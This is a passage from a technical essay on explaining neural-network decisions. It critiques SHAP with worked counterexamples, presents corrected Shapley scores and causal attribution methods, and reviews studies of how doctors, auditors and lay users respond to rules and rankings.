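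The experiment is good evidence that the indices can expose this kind of deception. It is weaker evidence about rankings in general, because a single factor drives most of these classifiers' decisions and the experiment checks only whether that factor ranks first.

### When Shapley values disagree with the rules

The same rules can serve as a check on other rankings. A factor is irrelevant if it occurs in no maximally general rule. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that such a factor should have an importance of 0, because nobody needs it to guarantee the decision or has to change it to reverse the decision. They therefore consider a method misleading if it ranks an irrelevant factor above a relevant one. Shapley values, in the form that SHAP tries to estimate, can produce such a ranking.

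In this form, the worth of a set of factors is the model's average output when those factors keep their actual values and the others vary over all allowed inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, where the case to explain is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
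| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The only maximally general rule is IF x₁ = 1 THEN the output is 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 when neither input is fixed, 1 when x₁ is fixed, 1.25 when x₂ is fixed, and 1 when both are. The inputs can be fixed in two orders.

| Order | Change due to x₁ | Change due to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
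| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | 0.25 |

The input that fully determines the output scores 0, because its two contributions cancel out. The irrelevant input gets all the credit.

Shapley values can also mislead for yes-or-no decisions. Marques-Silva and Huang describe a decision tree with four inputs that answers 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the answer is 0. The only maximally general rule for this case is IF x₂, x₃ and x₄ are 0 THEN 0, since x₁ cannot change the answer while the others are all 0. Yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.172 and the others have −0.120 each, so the irrelevant factor has the largest absolute value.

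To find out how common such cases are, they checked all 65,534 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no inputs that don't always give the same answer. Each function has 16 possible input combinations, which makes 1,048,544 cases. The last column shows the number of problems they found divided by the number of cases.

| Problem | Functions with at least one example | Share of cases, at most |
|---|---|---|
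| An irrelevant factor has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant factor ranks above a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant factor has a value of 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| A relevant factor has 0 while an irrelevant one does not | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant factor ranks first | 1.9% | 0.2% |

Marques-Silva and Huang emphasise the percentages of functions, which are much higher than the percentages of cases because a function counts if even one of its sixteen cases is bad. The percentages of cases are more useful to someone explaining a single decision.

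Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so Huang and Marques-Silva also examined more realistic ones. An irrelevant factor ranked above a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (19.7 per cent) for the meningitis tree and in 82 of 486 (about 17 per cent) for a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. For decision diagrams built from five public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent. These models are still small, because exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for large ones.

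In their earlier refutation paper, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that each of these problems can occur in functions with arbitrarily many inputs. The problems therefore don't disappear in larger models, though they could become rare. The proof guarantees only two functions of four inputs with the fourth problem in the table, whereas the exhaustive search found 2,592.

### What Shapley values can still tell a doctor

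The referral unit has irrelevant factors with non-zero Shapley values. For the patient whose one finding is a, the only rule is IF b, c and d are absent THEN do not refer. If all sixteen combinations are equally common, a has a Shapley value of +0.25 and the absence of each of the other findings has −0.25. Finding a is irrelevant by the definition, but its Shapley value is positive because it was the strongest evidence in favour of referral.

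Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence, arguing that the sign does not help because an irrelevant factor plays no role in changing the decision either. Nobody has to change a to get this patient referred, but adding b alone is enough only because a is present. Without a, the patient would need all three of the others. The definition of relevance leaves this out because it covers only which factors must stay or change, not how close the decision was.

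One of the meningitis cases has the same structure. The patient's rules are "over five and rural area" and "over five and no vomiting". The Shapley values are 0.357 for age, −0.143 for the absence of petechiae, and 0.045 each for the area and the absence of vomiting. Huang and Marques-Silva count this as a failure because petechiae are irrelevant here and outrank two relevant factors. But petechiae always lead to this answer when present, as the other patient's single-condition rule shows, so their absence can only have counted against it. A doctor might reasonably want to see the strongest evidence against the answer.

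Defenders of Shapley values can also cite a guarantee. *The Explanation Game* (2019), by Merrick and Taly, proves that an irrelevant feature always gets 0 in its version of the method, but it counts a feature as irrelevant only if the feature never affects the model's output for any input. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover x₂ in the example with two inputs, because x₂ is irrelevant when x₁ is 1 but affects the output when x₁ is 0.

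Huang and Marques-Silva answer several other objections:

- **The definition of relevance is arbitrary.** They took it from earlier research on logic. A stricter definition that allows only the shortest rules would never make an irrelevant factor relevant.
- **Other versions of Shapley values, such as those with a baseline, might avoid the problem.** Their first experiments found even more problems with baselines, but they give no figures.
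- **The two methods simply measure different things.** They reply that people who use Shapley values expect a factor without influence to get 0, and quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that promises this without defining "influence".

The last objection is the strongest, because "importance" can mean either moving the score or determining the decision. The counterexamples still show that a SHAP ranking is not a reliable list of what the decision depended on.

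### Corrected Shapley scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to how SHAP defines the worth of a set of factors, not to Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) keeps the formula but takes a new definition of worth from Shapley and Shubik's 1954 work on voting power. A set is worth 1 if its factors are sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise.

A factor then gets credit in each order where adding it makes the set sufficient. Adding an irrelevant factor never does this, so its score is 0. Adding a relevant factor does this in at least one order, when it comes just after the other conditions of one of its rules. Credit is never negative, so a relevant factor's score is above 0.

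In the example with two inputs, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the tree with four inputs, x₁ gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. In case A, a gets 1/2 and the others get 1/6 each, the same as the Shapley values calculated earlier from a patient with no findings. The corrected scores for the first meningitis patient follow from the four rules.

| Factor | Ordinary Shapley value | Corrected score |
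|---|---|---|
| Petechiae | 0.137 | 0.574 |
| Over five | 0.117 | 0.257 |
| Neck stiffness, no vomiting (each) | 0.012 | 0.074 |
| Seizures, headache (each) | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Urban area | 0 | 0.007 |
| No coma | −0.0003 | 0 |
| Male | 0.0004 | 0 |

The corrected scores rank petechiae first, as responsibility does, but they also take account of the other rules. The urban area, which is relevant, no longer scores 0. However, the corrected scores cannot be negative, so the ranking cannot show evidence against the decision.

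For a graded output, someone also has to decide how large a change must be to count. Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance δ, which is 0 in their two-input example. If δ is 0.5 instead, x₂ = 1 is also sufficient, because the output can only be 1 or 1.5. Both inputs are then relevant, and each gets a corrected score of 1/2. The contrast between a decisive input and an irrelevant one therefore depends on counting any change in the output, however small, as a different answer.

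### The cost of a complete list

All of these scores are easy to calculate from a complete list of rules. To get the list, Biradar and colleagues used an algorithm called MARCO, which works roughly like this:

1. Pick a set of factors that the search has not yet excluded, and ask the verifier whether they guarantee the decision.
2. If they do, delete conditions until a maximally general rule remains. Record the rule and exclude every set that contains it.
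3. If they don't, add factors for as long as the set still fails to guarantee the decision. The factors left out form a contrastive explanation. Exclude every set that includes none of them.
4. Stop when no sets remain.

The method works because the two kinds of explanation determine each other. A change can reverse a decision only if it breaks every rule, so a contrastive explanation must contain at least one condition from each rule. Reversing the loan approval, for example, would require changing the applicant's credit score, bank balance and either age or purpose.

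There can be far more maximally general rules than contrastive explanations. Suppose a network approves a machine if at least one sensor in each of ten pairs gives a normal reading, and on this machine all twenty sensors do. There are only ten contrastive explanations, one for each pair, and they are enough to show that every sensor is relevant. But a rule can include either sensor from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules to count.

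Corrected Shapley scores do not need the list of rules, but they also take a lot of computation. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* concludes that its proposed definitions of worth are at least as hard to compute as the old one. Létoffé and colleagues note that, even for a weighted vote, which has the same form as the referral unit, finding exact Shapley values belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast general solution. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can count how many sets reach each total instead of listing every set.

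Larger models therefore need approximations. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) proposes estimates that improve as the program finds more explanations, so the user can stop it at any time. But an unfinished list can give the wrong order. If the program stops in case A after finding "a and b" and "b, c and d", b has a count of 2 and a has a count of only 1.

Random sampling does not automatically solve this. A program could run the deletion algorithm many times with random orders and count the rules it returns. In case A, each of the four rules is equally likely, so the estimates would be right on average. But in the loan example, the algorithm returns "age and purpose" only if it tries to delete both the credit score and the bank balance before it tries age or purpose. That happens in one out of six orders, even though "age and purpose" is one of only three rules. The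 estimated attribution of age would therefore settle near 1/6 instead of 1/3, however long the program ran.

A researcher can find such errors by listing every rule for some small cases and comparing the exact ranking with the estimate. Marques-Silva and Huang report that a similar check found "little to no correlation" between SHAP's scores and exact Shapley values.

Corrected scores are easier to estimate. The program adds factors in a random order until the verifier proves that they are sufficient, then credits the last one added. With 1,000 random orders, the standard error of each score is at most 0.016. For a network with 13 inputs, like Levey's, finding the stopping point by binary search takes about four checks per order, or about 4,000 in total. If each check takes a second and the verifier always reaches an answer, scoring one applicant takes a little over an hour.

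## Causes inside the model and causes in the world

Even an exact ranking of the factors behind a decision describes only the network. A doctor can't rely on it to learn what makes patients better or worse, because a network can predict well from a pattern in which a factor appears to have the opposite of its real effect.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried several kinds of learning program on the records of patients with pneumonia, about 10 per cent of whom die. They wanted to predict which patients a hospital should admit and which could go home with antibiotics. Neural networks were the most accurate, but Caruana's group considered them unsafe for real patients and used logistic regression instead (Caruana, 2017). In a later summary, Verma and Gill (2021) report scores of 0.86 for the networks and 0.77 for logistic regression, on a measure where 1 means the model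 separates deaths from survivals perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

The warning came from a third program, which learned rules. One was IF the patient has asthma THEN the risk of death is lower. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them straight to intensive care. They also tended to seek help sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients whose survival depended on the extra care.

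The neural network learned from the same records, so it probably gave patients with asthma lower risk scores too. An exact attribution would then have correctly shown that asthma lowered the score. The score might also have been accurate for a patient who went on to receive the usual care, but using it to decide whether the patient needed that care would have been a mistake.

The researchers noticed the asthma problem only because a rule-learning program happened to produce a rule about it. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of another talk by Caruana, reports that a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk, presumably for similar reasons. The program had produced no rules about either. The group found these patterns years later with a more readable type of model, and believes that the original network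 had learned them too. Correcting the network for asthma alone would have left these two errors in place.

### A benefit with known rules

Doctors could reject the asthma rule because they knew something that the records left out. To find out how often a network misses the true reasons, a researcher needs a problem whose reasons are certain. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented one, a benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

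- be at least 60 if a woman or 65 if a man;
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- be the patient's spouse;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or further away if the spouse is an out-patient.

The conditions a claim must meet to qualify use 12 inputs, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. He trained three networks on 2,400 artificial claims, half of which qualified. He made each claim in the other half fail one chosen condition and filled in its remaining values at random, so most of these claims failed several conditions.

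The networks correctly decided between 98.75 and 99.25 per cent of new claims. Bench-Capon then varied the claimant's age while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Two of the networks approved claimants of almost any age. The third partly accounted for age and sex, but it approved people who were far too young and treated men's and women's pension ages as if they differed by 15 years instead of five. All three ignored the distance condition.

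A network can be this accurate using only four of the six conditions. Of the 1,200 claims that should fail, it rejects the 800 that Bench-Capon designed to fail one of those four. About half of the other 400 happen to fail the first of the four too, half of the remainder fail the second, and so on, which leaves only about 25 wrong approvals among 2,400 claims. When Bench-Capon tested the networks on claims that failed exactly one condition, their accuracy dropped to between 72 and 77 per cent.

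In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and larger training sets. For each of the two difficult conditions, they also built a separate test in which that condition alone decides the claim. These are the average accuracies over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer.

| Training claims | Ordinary test | Claims failing one condition | Age and sex test | Distance test |
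|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, most failures on several conditions | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000, most failures on several conditions | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400, each failure on one condition | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, each failure on one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that rejected every claim would score 57.5 per cent on the age and sex test and 50 per cent on the distance test, so the networks in the first row had learned essentially nothing about either condition. Adding more data helped, though much less than choosing the data better. But only someone who already knows the six conditions can choose claims that fail exactly one of them.

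The same group found a similar gap in a real area of law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage. After training on 500 cases, the networks decided about 96 to 98 per cent of all 1,024 possible cases correctly. On a test of whether the law could hold the person responsible for the act, they scored 91 to 94 per cent, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 87.5 per cent.

Ranking the inputs might not have exposed the missing conditions. Bench-Capon produced such a ranking by training a network in reverse, from the decision to the inputs, and ordering the inputs by how far their values moved from the neutral 0.5. Being the patient's spouse ranked first. Two irrelevant inputs ranked above the claimant's sex, and distance and patient type were not in the top twelve. Neither of those two inputs stands out alone because a qualifying claim can have either patient type and almost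 any distance, as long as the combination is right.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP to their own networks in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*. For the network in the first row of the table, SHAP left sex and patient type out of the top twenty inputs and gave distance about as much importance as the irrelevant inputs, which correctly pointed to a problem. For the network in the second row, it ranked both distance and patient type highly. An expert would have found this list reassuring, although the network decided only 64.4 per cent of claims correctly when these two inputs mattered. SHAP correctly identified that both inputs affected the output, but it could not show that the network combined them incorrectly.

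### Interventions and total effects

A structural causal model is a set of equations for how each variable is produced by others. It can be used to calculate what would happen in the world if someone changed a variable. Here is one for the pneumonia case with three variables and invented numbers. Asthma and intensive care are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the risk of death is a percentage.

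care := asthma

risk := 10 + 5 × asthma − 9 × care

The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. In this model, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but every patient with asthma receives intensive care, which lowers the risk by more than asthma raises it. In the records, the risk is therefore 6 per cent with asthma and 10 per cent without. A network that receives asthma as an input, but not care, will learn to predict a risk 4 percentage points lower for patients with asthma.

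An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Setting care to 0 for a patient with asthma raises the risk from 6 to 15 per cent. The network cannot predict this increase, because every patient with asthma in its training data received intensive care.

The total effect of asthma is −4, the sum of a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −9 through care. If a network received both asthma and care as inputs and learned the second equation, a method that treated the inputs as independent would hold care fixed and report +5 for asthma. Both numbers are correct despite their opposite signs, because +5 measures only the direct effect, while −4 also includes the effect through care.

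Indirect effects can also change the order of the factors. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) discusses a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. A simplified example without job role could have a network score of 2 × status + 3 × education, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and high status always leads to high education.

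| Input | Effect if the inputs are independent | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Education | 3 | 3 |

Status ranks first if changing it also changes education; otherwise, education ranks first. An auditor may need both rankings. Reddy and colleagues argue that, for fairness, status should have no direct effect on income, although it can affect income indirectly through education and job role.

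An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so its weights contain only the direct effects. Reddy and colleagues add connections that follow a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and train them together with the rest of the network. The trained network can separate direct from indirect effects, but an organisation that already uses an ordinary network would have to train a new one.

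### Actual causes

Total effects measure how much a change would matter. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause instead picks out the factors that brought about one particular decision. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply the 2015 version of the definition to neural networks. A set of factors is an actual cause of a decision if it meets three requirements:

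1. The factors and the decision both occurred.
2. Changing the factors reverses the decision, if necessary while certain other variables stay at their actual values. These fixed variables are the contingency.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second requirement.

A contingency matters when changing one factor causes another to take its place. Suppose a network flags a patient if either of two blood tests is positive, and the laboratory runs the second test only when the first is negative. This patient's first test was positive. Had it been negative, the laboratory would have run the second, which would also have been positive, and the network would still have flagged the patient. But if we hold the second test fixed as not run, a negative first test reverses the decision. The first test is therefore an actual cause, under the contingency that the second test is not run.

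The referral of the patient in case A is overdetermined in another way, because all four findings are present. The weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the threshold is 6. Holding the other findings at their actual values keeps them present, so no contingency can make a single finding a cause. If the findings are independent, the actual causes are the smallest combinations whose removal reverses the referral. Earlier versions of the definition also allowed contingencies that never occurred, such as a patient without b, so each finding would be a cause by itself under them.

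Now suppose that d is an infection that produces the symptoms b and c. Removing d also removes b and c, so the score falls from 11 to 5 and the unit no longer refers the patient.

| Cause if the findings are independent | Score after the change, if d produces b and c | Still an actual cause? |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3 | yes |
| a and c | 4 | yes |
| a and d | 0 | no, d is enough |
| b, c and d | 5 | no, d is enough |

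Finding d has the smallest weight, but it is now the only finding that is a cause by itself. Its total effect on the score is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, compared with 5 for finding a. Dependence between inputs can shorten a list of causes, much as it shortens maximally general rules.

### Searching for every cause

To find all the actual causes, a program has to consider three roles for each variable. It can belong to the cause, belong to the contingency, or respond freely to the changes. With *n* variables there are up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 variables. Strobel and colleagues avoid checking most of them individually:

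1. Their program, CausEx, tries possible causes from the smallest to the largest and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found.
2. It changes the factors in the set but leaves open which other variables belong to the contingency. It then uses branch and bound, as rule verifiers do, but passes the possible values through the causal equations before the network.
3. When the bounds are inconclusive, it branches on the role of one more variable, which either belongs to the contingency or responds freely.

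They tested the program on randomly generated causal models with yes-or-no variables and networks of 480 hidden units, with a limit of three minutes per case. It finished every case with up to 28 variables, with a median time of 34.5 seconds at 28 variables. With 30 variables, a third of the cases ran out of time. Exhaustive search failed from 22 variables onwards. In causal models with 10 variables, using much larger networks did not noticeably slow the program.

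Some of the resulting lists are too long for anyone to read. In one set of tests with 28 variables, the average number of causes per case ranged from about 2,200 to 11,100, depending on the structure of the causal model. Limiting the search to causes with few factors shortens the lists, but a limit of eight factors would have missed about 40 per cent of the causes in the main experiment.

Strobel and colleagues also tried a more practical case, the largest food-aid programme in the United States. They trained a network to flag households whose benefits might contain an error, so that officials could decide which cases to review. The network had 20 yes-or-no inputs, ten of which followed from the others. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" follows from the separate inputs for age and disability. The network flagged 11 distinct household profiles in the test data.

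The researchers searched for causes twice, first accounting for the dependencies between inputs and then treating all 20 inputs as independent. The second search could change a household in impossible ways, such as removing its only elderly member but leaving "has an elderly or disabled member" true. It found a median of 50 causes per profile, compared with 23 in the first search.

| Causes found when dependencies were ignored | Number | Share |
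|---|---|---|
| Spurious: the change no longer removes the flag once the other inputs respond | 167 | 14.9% |
| Also a cause when dependencies are included | 166 | 14.8% |
| The change still removes the flag, but a smaller one would be enough | 785 | 70.2% |
| Total | 1,118 | |

The 14.9 per cent figure applies to one network and one simplified version of the benefit rules, which leaves out deductions and state waivers. The spurious share was 5 per cent on the randomly generated models. In both experiments, a much larger share of the reported causes contained factors that the dependencies made unnecessary.

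Even a complete and correct list explains only why the network flagged a household. The network was right about 62.8 per cent of households, compared with 60.3 per cent for always giving the more common answer. A proven cause of the flag is therefore weak evidence about why a benefit was wrong. Likewise, in the pneumonia case, asthma could be an actual cause of a low risk score, because the causal model describes how the inputs affect one another but the score still comes from the network.

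### CENNET and causal Shapley values

The food-aid researchers could copy their causal equations from federal regulations. Most experts have no such document. *A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda, 2025) describes CENNET, a method that tries to learn the causal structure from data instead.

CENNET examines each unit in the network's last hidden layer and uses a causal search algorithm to find the inputs most directly connected with it. The algorithm discards an input if the correlation between that input and the unit disappears once certain other variables are held constant. For instance, if fever and headache occur together only because an infection causes both, and the unit responds to the infection, the search should keep the infection and discard the two symptoms.

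It then ranks the remaining inputs, alone and in combination, by how much they help to explain the units' values. For one unit, this explanatory power is

log [P(unit's value | inputs) / P(unit's value)].

Suppose a unit is on in 20 per cent of all records, 40 per cent of those with a fever, and 80 per cent of those with both a fever and a rash. Using natural logarithms, fever has a power of log 2 = 0.69, and the combination has a power of log 4 = 1.39. CENNET multiplies each power by the number of points the unit contributes to the score, so if the unit contributes 3 points, fever gets 2.08 and the combination gets 4.16. It then adds these products over all units with positive power, plus a constant from the output layer. A doctor can therefore see that two findings together explain the decision better than either does alone, which a list of separate attributions does not show.

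Causal Shapley values, which appeared in 2020, still average over every order, but when an input joins the set, an intervention sets it to its actual value and the inputs it causes change accordingly. In the income example, suppose half of the people have high status and high education and the other half have neither. The average score is 2.5, and a person who has both gets a score of 5.

| Order | Credit to status | Credit to education |
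|---|---|---|
| Status, then education | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Education, then status | 5 − 4 = 1 | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Average | 1.75 | 0.75 |

In the first order, setting status to high also makes education high, so then setting education to high adds nothing to the score. In the second, setting education to high does not change status, which is still high for only half of the people, so the average score is 4. Ordinary Shapley values that treat the inputs as independent would reverse the ranking, giving status 1 and education 1.5.

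Reddy and colleagues point out that causal Shapley values differ from causal effects. Setting status to high raises the average score by 2.5, but the causal Shapley value for status is only 1.75 because the credit is split between status and education.

### Where the arrows come from

All of these methods depend on a causal graph or on assumptions that take its place. In the income example, status and education always have the same value in the data, and at least three different graphs would explain this.

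| Causal graph | Status | Education | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status causes education | 1.75 | 0.75 | status |
| Education causes status | 0.50 | 2.00 | education |
| A third, unrecorded variable causes both | 1.00 | 1.50 | education |

The network, the person and the records are the same in every row. No amount of similar data would show which graph is right, so someone has to know how education and status affect each other or run an experiment.

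Missing arrows can distort the results as much as reversed ones. When Strobel and colleagues removed all the arrows from their randomly generated models, the search returned 59 per cent more causes but only a third of the true ones. Apart from this test, they assume the graph they are given is correct, so their proofs cannot reveal a mistake in it.

Learning the graph from data replaces the expert's judgement with other assumptions. Isozaki and colleagues acknowledge that a connection the search leaves in place may be due to a direct cause, a hidden variable, or the way the records were selected. Reddy and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects two of the variables in the graph.

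Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, rank inputs by estimating each input's effect on a model's output from recorded inputs and outputs. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, and note that observational data alone cannot test this. The assumption is fairly safe for the model's output if the analyst has every input, because nothing else can affect the output. It is much riskier for a patient's outcome. For example, the pneumonia network might never have received information about intensive care, which helped determine who survived.

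An expert who isn't sure about an arrow in the causal graph can calculate the ranking under each plausible graph. If the same factor always comes first, the uncertainty doesn't affect that result. If the order changes, as it does for status and education, the expert needs to settle the question about the arrow before acting on the ranking.

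## What experts do with rankings and rules

An expert who receives a correct ranking or a proven rule may still make the same decisions as before. Researchers have shown explanations to doctors, auditors and members of the public and measured four outcomes. Acceptance is whether people trust or follow the system's advice. Understanding is whether they know how the system reaches its decisions. Decision accuracy is the share of their own final decisions that are right, and error detection is the share of wrong advice that they reject.

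An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. Suppose a system gives three doctors the same yes-or-no advice about 30 patients, and the advice is correct for 20 of them. Each doctor uses it differently.

| | Right advice followed (of 20) | Wrong advice followed (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Doctor 2 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Doctor 3 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

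Doctor 1 accepts every recommendation and so catches no errors. Doctor 2 catches half of the errors but also rejects five good recommendations, so both doctors make 20 correct decisions. Lacave and Díez hope for something like Doctor 3, because they write that without explanations users would be reluctant to accept right advice and unable to reject wrong advice. If an experiment measured only how often doctors follow the advice, Doctor 1 would rank first.

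### What physicians and auditors wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what a computer consultation system should be able to do. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not. They rated 15 possible demands on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the averages.

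| A consultation system should … | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

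Explanation came first in the survey, but this doesn't show that the physicians valued it more than accuracy, because the only two statements about accuracy required that the system never make a mistake. A physician could dismiss that as unrealistic and still insist on a system as accurate as a specialist. Teach and Shortliffe also conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate it is. They may be right, but the survey didn't test this, since nobody in it used or rejected a system.

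Half of the people on the course answered the questions again afterwards. Learning more about computers had raised their average demand from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of the demands was the same.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, studied how explanations affect people's opinions of a system's conclusions. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing, which offered three kinds of explanation: a trace of the rules (as in MYCIN), an account of the strategy, and a justification. The explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes most.

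Ye and Johnson expect the same result in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Because such decisions are hard to verify, it is also hard to tell whether the auditors were right to change their minds. A good justification for a wrong conclusion could raise acceptance just as well.

### One doctor's marks for extracted rules

For *Explaining Predictions from a Neural Network Ensemble One at a Time* (2002), Wall, Cunningham and Walsh asked a doctor to judge rules extracted from neural networks. The networks predicted which children with symptoms of bronchiolitis, a chest infection, should stay in hospital overnight. They were trained on 132 cases with 22 inputs each, and each prediction was a vote among several networks.

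The program extracted a separate set of rules from each network. To explain a decision, it kept only the rules that had contributed to the winning vote and ranked them by how typical the child was of the training cases each rule covered. For each numerical condition in a rule, it measured how many standard deviations the child's value was from the average of those cases, and it used the largest distance as the rule's score. For example, a child who was 0.3 standard deviations from the average on one condition and 1.2 on another would give the rule a score of 1.2. Rules with lower scores ranked higher.

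Many rules tied, so the researchers ordered them as the doctor suggested. For a child who should stay, they put the shortest rule first, because one worrying symptom can be reason enough. For a child who could go home, they put the longest rule first, because a doctor wants to see that none of the warning signs is present. A maximally general rule would leave out the absence of any warning sign that was not needed to prove the network's decision, even though a doctor may want to read it before sending the child home.

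The doctor judged rules for ten children. For comparison, he also judged rules from a single decision tree that reproduced the networks' joint vote.

| | Rules from the separate networks | Rules from the single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Rules judged | 60 | 17 |
| Excellent | 6 (10%) | 2 (12%) |
| Wrong, or with a wrong or misleading condition | about 6 (10%) | 3 (18%) |

Wall and colleagues found the single tree's rules less useful. The tree supplied fewer excellent rules, but excellent rules made up almost the same share of the rules judged for each method. The difference in wrong rules is also too small to mean much.

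The paper calls the doctor an independent expert, although he had supplied the data and has the same name as its third author. He rated rules "excellent" when they almost exactly matched the published criteria for the decision, so his ratings measured whether the rules were medically sound, not whether they described the networks. On average, each set of rules agreed with its network in 84 per cent of cases, and the networks' joint vote was right in 73 per cent. A rule could therefore be rated highly for stating what the network should have done, even if the network did something else. The study also didn't test whether the rules helped the doctor make better decisions.

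### Solving problems with tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) tested how well people could use a model written out in full. The participants, who were inexperienced users rather than domain experts, solved problems using decision tables, decision trees, ordinary IF-THEN rules and oblique rules, whose conditions compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The referral unit's formula, 5a + 3b + 2c + 1d ≥ 6, is an oblique rule. Participants did significantly better with decision tables on accuracy, speed and confidence, and most preferred them.

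A decision table for the referral unit could look like this.

| a | b | c | d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | either | refer |
| yes | no | yes | either | refer |
| yes | no | no | yes | refer |
| yes | no | no | no | do not refer |
| no | yes | yes | yes | refer |
| no | yes | yes | no | do not refer |
| no | yes | no | either | do not refer |
| no | no | either | either | do not refer |

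Anyone can find the right row for a patient without doing arithmetic. But the third row includes the absence of b and c, even though neither absence was needed for the referral. A path through a decision tree can include unneeded conditions in the same way. A doctor could therefore use the table to predict every decision correctly and still misjudge which findings mattered. The formula contains the weights, but participants found that format harder to use.

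### Rules, examples and insulin

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) ran two experiments, each with 45 lay participants, on imaginary advice for people with type 1 diabetes. The system recommended either more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Each situation contained three factors from a list of nine, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep or mood, and three of the nine never affected the advice. One group received a rule with the decisive factor and its threshold, another received an example of an earlier situation, and a control group received no explanation.

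The first experiment measured understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants had to predict the system's advice in 30 new ones and name the factor that determined it. In the second experiment, the system was wrong a third of the time. Participants learned this from feedback during practice, then made 30 decisions while viewing the system's advice and explanation.

| Outcome | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation |
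|---|---|---|
| Naming the decisive factor | better | no clear difference |
| Predicting the advice | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Participants' own rating of their understanding | higher | no clear difference |
| Following the advice | more often | more often |
| Making correct decisions | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Participants who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that mattered, but not at predicting what the system would do. This may be partly because the situations were too easy, since even people without an explanation named the right factor nearly 70 per cent of the time. Several participants also said they had difficulty applying the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held.

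People's ratings of their own understanding did not reflect either result. The correlation between these ratings and people's ability to predict the advice was −0.007. A researcher who had used only a questionnaire would have concluded that rules helped people understand the system, without learning that rules improved only their ability to name factors.

In the second experiment, explanations raised acceptance of the advice without clearly improving accuracy. The evidence for higher acceptance is stronger for examples than for rules. Van der Waa and colleagues excluded an outlier from the rules group who had followed only a third of the advice. This changed the result of the analysis, and even then the difference between rules and no explanation was only just significant (p = 0.049).

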